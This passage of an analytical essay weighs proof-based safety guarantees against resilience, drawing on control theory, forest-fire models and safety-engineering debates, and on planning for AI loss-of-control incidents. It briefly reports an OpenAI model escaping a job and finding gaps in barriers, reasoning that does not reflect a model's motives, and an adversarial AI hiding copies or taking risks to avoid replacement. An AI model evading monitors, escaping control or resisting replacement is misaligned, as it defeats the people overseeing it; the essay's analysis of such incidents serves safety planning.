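The fixed limits also loosen as a model becomes more useful, so they are strongest when the fewest people depend on it. Once OpenAI's staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The company then relies more on the model's training, on classifiers and on monitoring. Monitoring covers the model's written reasoning, among other things, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has warned that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives.

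OpenAI investigates failed safeguards even when they cause no harm, which is sensible because it may get little other warning. Bloomfield and Rushby say that resilience can't be the main strategy where failure would be irreversible, but that its techniques for spotting near misses can still give early warning.

### Planning for a loss of control

If every barrier fails, someone has to regain control and then restore whatever the incident and the response damaged. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) argues that research has concentrated on preventing such incidents and neglected what to do afterwards. Its strict definition of loss of control requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's September escape would not qualify, because the company could stop the job.

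The paper recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. In an accidental loss of control, systems may interact too fast for people to intervene, as in a stock-market flash crash. The paper's remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that is quick to reset, like a trading halt or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A breaker that fails should disconnect the system, as Control Room does. An adversarial AI works against the response, so people should escalate step by step, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or even power grids, with higher authority required for each step. They should reverse a step only after verifying that the threat has gone, because a hidden copy of the AI could otherwise restart when the network came back.

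A shutdown could itself be a catastrophe, since a long power cut would threaten food, water and medical care for millions or even billions of people. This is the paper's main argument for planning recovery in advance. Suppose a shutdown would do harm C, and would prevent harm L if the threat is real. On a simple expected-value view, leaders should order it when the probability of a real threat is greater than C/L. If the shutdown would do a tenth of the harm it might prevent, the threshold is 10 percent. Food reserves and backup power that halved the shutdown's harm would lower the threshold to 5 percent, and leaders might then act in time. A lower threshold also means more false alarms, although each would do less damage. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for the most drastic shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm.

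A second kind of preparation is meant to keep recovery possible. For example, power stations could keep manual shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots could stop unless they regularly received cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control. The aim is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that hold however intelligent the AI is. Gruetzemacher assumes here that systems secure today would stay secure against a superintelligent attacker. That is a large assumption, given that OpenAI's models have twice found gaps in barriers that the barriers' makers trusted.

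The framework also assumes that people detect the incident and can tell what kind it is, which are both outside its scope. Yet the choice between a quick reset and a lasting shutdown depends on knowing whether there is an adversary. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this gap, along with unclear boundaries between severity levels and the lack of a plan for international coordination. Nobody has tested the framework in an exercise or an incident.

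The paper seems too optimistic on two points. It calls resilience politically tractable, but also notes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. It suggests that good preparation would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but elsewhere warns that an AI that expects to be replaced might take great risks. The case for preparation still holds, because food reserves and manual shutdown controls would be useful in many other disasters.

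The framework is a poor fit for "slow capture", the paper's term for institutions coming to depend on AI over several years while their staff lose the skills to work without it. The paper treats this as an accidental loss of control and prescribes circuit breakers for such accidents. A breaker could disconnect a power company's AI in seconds, but the company would still need people who could run the grid without it.

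## Whether guarantees and resilience must compete

A power company can buy a breaker that disconnects its AI and also pay staff who know how to run the grid without it. This suggests that an organisation can have both guarantees and resilience if it pays for both. Some researchers suspect a deeper conflict, because protecting a system against expected trouble may make it more vulnerable to unexpected trouble. The best support for this view comes from control theory, the mathematics of machines that correct themselves.

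### Bode's integral

A feedback loop measures what a system is doing, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. Cruise control does this for a car's speed. The correction always comes slightly late, which hardly matters on a long hill. But on a road that rises and falls quickly, the controller may add power for a climb just as the car starts downhill, which makes the change in speed worse.

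Engineers describe this effect with the sensitivity function (its letter S has nothing to do with a specification):

S(s) = 1/(1 + L(s))

L describes how a signal changes in one pass around the loop, through the controller and the system it controls. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response to a disturbance that rises and falls at frequency ω, in radians per second (rad/s). The size of S at that frequency is the factor by which feedback multiplies the disturbance's effect. A size of 0.1 means feedback cuts the effect to a tenth, and a size of 2 means it doubles the effect.

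The American engineer Hendrik Bode found that, for a suitable stable loop,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Suppose a loop cuts disturbances tenfold across a band 1 rad/s wide. Since ln 0.1 is about −2.303, the area of amplification elsewhere must be 2.303. Spreading that area over 10 rad/s gives an average amplification of e^0.2303, or 1.26, while spreading it over only 2 rad/s gives e^1.151, or 3.16. These are geometric averages, so the peak amplification may be higher.

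Chen gives the conditions in *Principles of Feedback Design*. The loop must be linear, with equations that do not change over time. L and S must be stable and rational (ratios of two polynomials), and L must shrink at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If L shrinks only as fast as 1/ω, the integral can be negative, and the loop then removes more disturbance than it adds.

Engineers cannot make the amplification too small to notice by spreading it over an endless range of frequencies. As Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable*, even a thin layer requires the loop to respond almost exactly as designed over the whole range. Real hardware does so only up to a limit, the available bandwidth, because of power limits, digital processing and behaviour missing from the engineers' model. Engineers can therefore move the amplification between frequencies within that limit but cannot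 remove it, which is why Stein compares them to ditch diggers, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

Systems that run away when left alone are harder to control because their integral is positive, so amplification always outweighs reduction. For example, a stick balanced upright on a hand, with all its weight at the top, falls away at a rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the stick's length. Stein assumes that a person can respond reliably up to about two cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s. The lowest sensitivity the person can hold across that range is then e^(πp/12.6), which is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for a 25-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. Small errors in the person's response therefore matter far more with a short stick.

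Stein first made this argument in a lecture in December 1989, ten months after a prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, crashed on landing. The lecture was partly a warning that modern design software can hide such limits from engineers but cannot remove them.

Under Bode's integral, improving a feedback system's protection against some disturbances weakens its protection against others. This tradeoff doesn't force a choice between proof and adaptation, since an engineer who knows the whole sensitivity curve can prove a bound at every frequency. It becomes dangerous when the design basis includes only slow disturbances, because each improvement against those would appear to have no downside while making the system more sensitive to fast ones that nobody had listed. Engineers can also work around the limit with faster hardware, which widens the available bandwidth, or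 with advance information, as when a driver sees the next hill coming and acts before feedback has anything to correct.

### A forest designed for known fires

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of a forest. A forester chooses which squares of a grid to plant, knowing how likely a spark is to land on each one. One spark then lands, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. The best designs pack the trees into compact patches separated by firebreaks, with small patches where sparks are likely and large ones where they are rare. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, such designs left trees standing on more than 90 percent of the squares on average.

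But a single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch, and if sparks start to land where they used to be rare, the large patches burn. The system is robust to the uncertainty that its designer planned for but hypersensitive to flaws and surprises, a combination that Carlson and Doyle call highly optimised tolerance.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Firebreaks divide a strip of forest into eight patches, and each fire burns exactly one patch. The forester expects 90 percent of fires to start in the western half. The best plan for that forecast puts six patches in the west, each with 8.3 percent of the forest, and two in the east, each with 25 percent. A forester who ignored the forecast might make all eight patches equal. The table gives the average share of the forest that burns.

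| Where fires actually start | Optimised forest | Forest with equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the west, as expected | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Half in the west, half in the east | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| 90% in the east | 23.3% | 12.5% |

Planning for the forecast saves 2.5 percentage points if the forecast is right and costs almost 11 if it is exactly wrong.

Caution can reduce yield even less than this. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) redesigned the forest for someone who minds one huge fire more than many small ones. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and disastrously large fires became much rarer. They conjecture that planting mistakes and changes in where sparks land would also do less damage to such a forest, and add that caution could reduce yield more in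 other models.

The forest with equal patches also has the stronger guarantee. A single fire can burn at most 12.5 percent of it, wherever the fire starts, compared with 25 percent of the optimised forest. The optimised forest is fragile because it depends on a forecast of where sparks will land, and a guarantee that covers every starting point does not need one. So in this model, the design that is easier to defend with a proof also copes better with a change in where sparks land. A different kind of surprise, such as a wind that carries embers across the firebreaks, would defeat both designs.

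### From equations to organisations

Both results apply to a hospital, a railway or an AI company only by analogy, so neither shows that an organisation has a fixed amount of fragility that it can move around but not reduce. An organisation has no function L that anyone could write down, and its staff can change the rules halfway through an emergency, so it does not meet the conditions of Bode's theorem. Carlson and Doyle insist that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, and it describes even forests poorly. Newman and colleagues calculated that the number of fires above a given size should fall as that size to the power −1.5, but for real forest fires the power is about −0.5.

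Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue more broadly that most of the complexity in advanced technology exists to make it robust, and that this complexity creates new weaknesses. One of their examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Shortly after launch, a software error crashed the backup flight computer and, moments later, the main one. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and was not needed at that stage of the flight. The backup protected the rocket against broken hardware but not against a mistake that both computers shared. Alderson and Doyle acknowledge that they do not explicitly address human and policy issues, which can matter more than the technology.

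Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the idea further, warning that AI systems may become so embedded in society that highly optimised tolerance leads to accidents. The concern is reasonable, but their two-page position paper contains no model of how this would happen.

Alderson and Doyle also observe that simulation has made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions are idealised enough. Woods calls this problem Doyle's catch. A system that works in such a demonstration still needs enough robustness to work under real conditions. The catch also applies to proofs, because a proof demonstrates a property within a model, and to simulator tests like Boeing's, which left out the faulty sensor.

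A team can prove a design and then test it in realistic conditions, as ClearSy did with the platform doors in Paris, so Doyle's catch does not by itself make guarantees and resilience compete. They compete only if an impressive demonstration persuades managers that the rest of the work is unnecessary.

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby give a more practical reason to expect a conflict. To prepare for events outside the design basis, engineers may give a system more resources, more varied equipment and more connections. These additions might make the system more expensive and worse at handling events inside the design basis. For example, a railway could buy door controllers from two makers so that one unknown flaw could not disable every station. Engineers would then have two designs to verify, and staff two sets of faults to learn. Bloomfield and Rushby present the conflict as a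 possibility and do not measure it. They also advise that resilience measures should loosen the connections between parts of a system, since measures that add complexity can help a failure spread. The protections around DynamoDB's address records helped a failure spread in this way.

### The dispute between Leveson and Hollnagel

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety and flexibility do not conflict. In *Safety III*, Leveson writes that resilience, flexibility and adaptability are important goals, but that engineers must build them into the whole system, not just rely on how operators behave. In Leveson's view, Safety-II focuses almost entirely on operator behavior.

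Leveson also disputes Erik Hollnagel's claim that pursuing safety by preventing bad outcomes competes with productivity. Accidents are very bad for production, and operators who don't have to worry that their next action will cause a tragedy can usually focus more on working efficiently. On this view, a good guarantee gives people more freedom. The fishing skippers who wanted a better anti-collision system would probably agree, though they might offset the safety gain by taking more risk.

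Much of the dispute is about whether Safety-I exists. Hollnagel describes it as assuming that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson replies that no engineer she has met believes this, and that engineers commonly use the phrase "unknown unknowns" for what they miss. If risk assessors thought they had foreseen and dealt with every hazard, they would have no risk left to assess. Practice also varies widely between industries. Leveson says that Hollnagel confuses workplace safety with the safety of products and systems, which are almost entirely different fields.

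Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes money and attention from methods that work better. She compares it to practices in industries that have many accidents and usually blame the operators for them.

This last charge is hard to square with what Hollnagel says about operators. His page *Resilience Engineering* starts from the idea that people always try to do what they think is right in the situation, and that failures come about in the same way as successes, which is close to the opposite of blaming operators. He also writes there that the field studies resilient performance, not resilience as one side of a dichotomy. Hollnagel would keep existing safety practices and add the study of what goes well, a conclusion Leveson finds puzzling after 200 pages of criticism of those practices. So neither thinks an organisation has to choose between preventing accidents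 and being able to adapt.

Hollnagel's picture of Safety-I also fits some real cases, even if it is unfair to engineering as a whole. The London hospital investigators come close to it, since they usually responded to a failed check by lengthening the checklist. So does Boeing, which assumed that pilots would react within a known time, as a component would. Leveson allows that a very few organisations with unsophisticated methods may work this way, but Boeing is not an obvious example of one.

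Leveson and Hollnagel disagree more seriously about where flexibility comes from. At Clapham Common, the train had a valve for opening its doors from outside, but habits at the station delayed its use. Leveson could call this a design failure, since for her the system includes rules, training and management. Hollnagel could say that only a study of daily work would have revealed those habits. Both would be right, and London Underground needed the valve and someone who knew they were allowed to use it.

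*Variability*, a 2019 conference paper by Ale, Hartford and Slater, proposes combining Safety-I, Safety-II and resilience so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. They expect AI systems that learn from their surroundings to be more variable and less predictable than older machines. Safety-II seems better suited to such systems because it relies on people to handle variation. But believing that people will cope can weaken efforts to prevent failures, and people can learn from an error only after it happens. A society that can rebuild a highway bridge after it collapses is resilient in that sense, but few people would call a bridge safe if it had a significant chance of collapsing. Ale and colleagues also admit that Safety-II and resilience are mostly qualitative, which makes them hard to weigh against prevention in a cost-benefit analysis.

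### Comparisons on AI systems

Research comparing the two approaches for AI consists mostly of arguments and frameworks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of making AI safer. One improves the components through better benchmark scores, alignment training, filters and adversarial testing. The other, systems safety, manages technology, staff, incentives and regulators together as a whole. The paper's evidence comes from past disasters, including the Challenger explosion, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the 737 MAX. One AI example is a model that selected patients for extra care, using their past spending to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

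These cases show convincingly that a component can do what its designers asked and still cause harm. They are weaker evidence about which approach works better, because a list of disasters leaves out organisations that had the same bad habits but no disaster. Leveson's own tradition, systems safety, also includes a great deal of prevention by design, so the contrast is not really between guarantees and adaptation.

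Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, combine the approaches instead of comparing them. Their framework uses reliability engineering to prevent failures before an AI system enters service and resilience engineering to recover from failures afterwards. They apply it to status records of AI services, including OpenAI's. Such records do suggest how a comparison might work. A standard formula for the share of time that a service is available is

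availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A service that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 99.0 percent of the time. Doubling the time between failures raises this to 99.5 percent, and so does halving the repair time. A manager who cared only about availability could buy whichever improvement was cheaper. But availability measures only downtime, and a faster restart does not undo the harm if an AI system has leaked medical records or injured someone.

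In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer putting safeguards around an untrusted model to trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They also want society to adapt to become more resilient to misuse and failure. They base these views on experience with older critical systems and report no experiment.

Two experiments on AI agents come closest to a direct test. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents with and without CaMeL's fixed plan, which measures how much a strict limit hinders ordinary work, but not how well either agent recovers from an unfamiliar failure. Anthropic compared people with an automatic classifier at approving commands, but the classifier offers no formal guarantee, and the task is routine and tests little of a person's ability to improvise.

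None of these works tested both approaches on one system with equal resources. Someone may have done so under another name, but a fair comparison would be difficult to run. Two teams could receive the same budget to protect copies of a simulated cloud service. One would spend it on proofs and guards, the other on spare capacity, better displays and practice. A third group would then cause failures, some from a list both teams had seen and some invented after they had finished.

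The result would depend heavily on the mix of failures. Suppose that proofs and guards prevented 90 percent of the harm from listed failures and none of the harm from unlisted ones, while preparation for surprises prevented half of all harm. If unlisted failures caused a share q of the potential harm, the first team would be left with 0.1 + 0.9q of it and the second with 0.5. Proofs and guards would do better if q was below about 44 percent. These numbers are invented, but any real test would have a similar break-even point, and q is very hard to estimate because nobody has foreseen the unlisted failures.

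### Three meanings of "trade-off"

People who say that guarantees and resilience trade off may mean that the two compete for money and attention, that guarantees restrict what people can do, or that automation erodes skill. These problems have different causes and remedies.

Guarantees and resilience compete for money as any two expenses do, because money spent on a proof cannot also be spent on a drill. They also compete for attention, and this competition gets worse when guarantees succeed. Woods lists three grounds on which organisations avoid investing in the capacity to adapt: surprises are rare, the record is improving, and people respond badly only because they did not follow the rules. A guarantee that works well would make all three more persuasive. In the interview with Increment, Woods objects that reliability is a record of the past, and that the future will be different because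 resources are finite and change is constant. That is a good reason to keep some adaptive capacity, but it does not establish how much a manager should buy.

Ale and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, in which confidence in people's ability to cope becomes an excuse for weak prevention. Neither effect is inevitable. A separate budget for drills would stop them from being cut when the safety record is good, and AI that writes proofs cheaply should leave more money for other work. Some work supports both guarantees and resilience, such as modelling what pilots can and cannot tell about their aircraft.

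The conflict between guarantees and resilience is closest to unavoidable when a guarantee restricts what a system can do. If a rule has the same information in two situations, and an action is right in one and disastrous in the other, the rule must allow the action in both or forbid it in both. An agent's permission rule has this problem when neither Bob's new address nor an attacker's address has access to the file. An emergency brake has it when its inputs are the same on wet and dry roads.

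This is more a limit on information than a defect of guarantees, because a person with the same information would do no better. People improve on a rule when they know something it leaves out, for instance that Bob joined the project this morning. The conflict therefore shrinks as the rule uses better information, and grows when a designer gives people no way to act on what they know. An override solves that problem, but the guarantee then depends on whoever can use the override.

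Restrictions can also create options. Alderson and Doyle describe the architecture of good networks as "constraints that deconstrain". Shared protocols rule out some designs, but they let engineers combine very different parts and replace them later. Strict rules about blood do something similar for a trauma team. Alderson and Doyle admit that researchers have not properly formalised this role of architecture, so it is hard to predict which constraints will help.

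The erosion of skill that Bainbridge described can occur without any restriction. It comes from lack of practice, so a formally verified tool that people operated by hand all day would not cause it. Part of the problem is again one of money, because an organisation can pay for regular practice, but it cannot buy practice at real emergencies.
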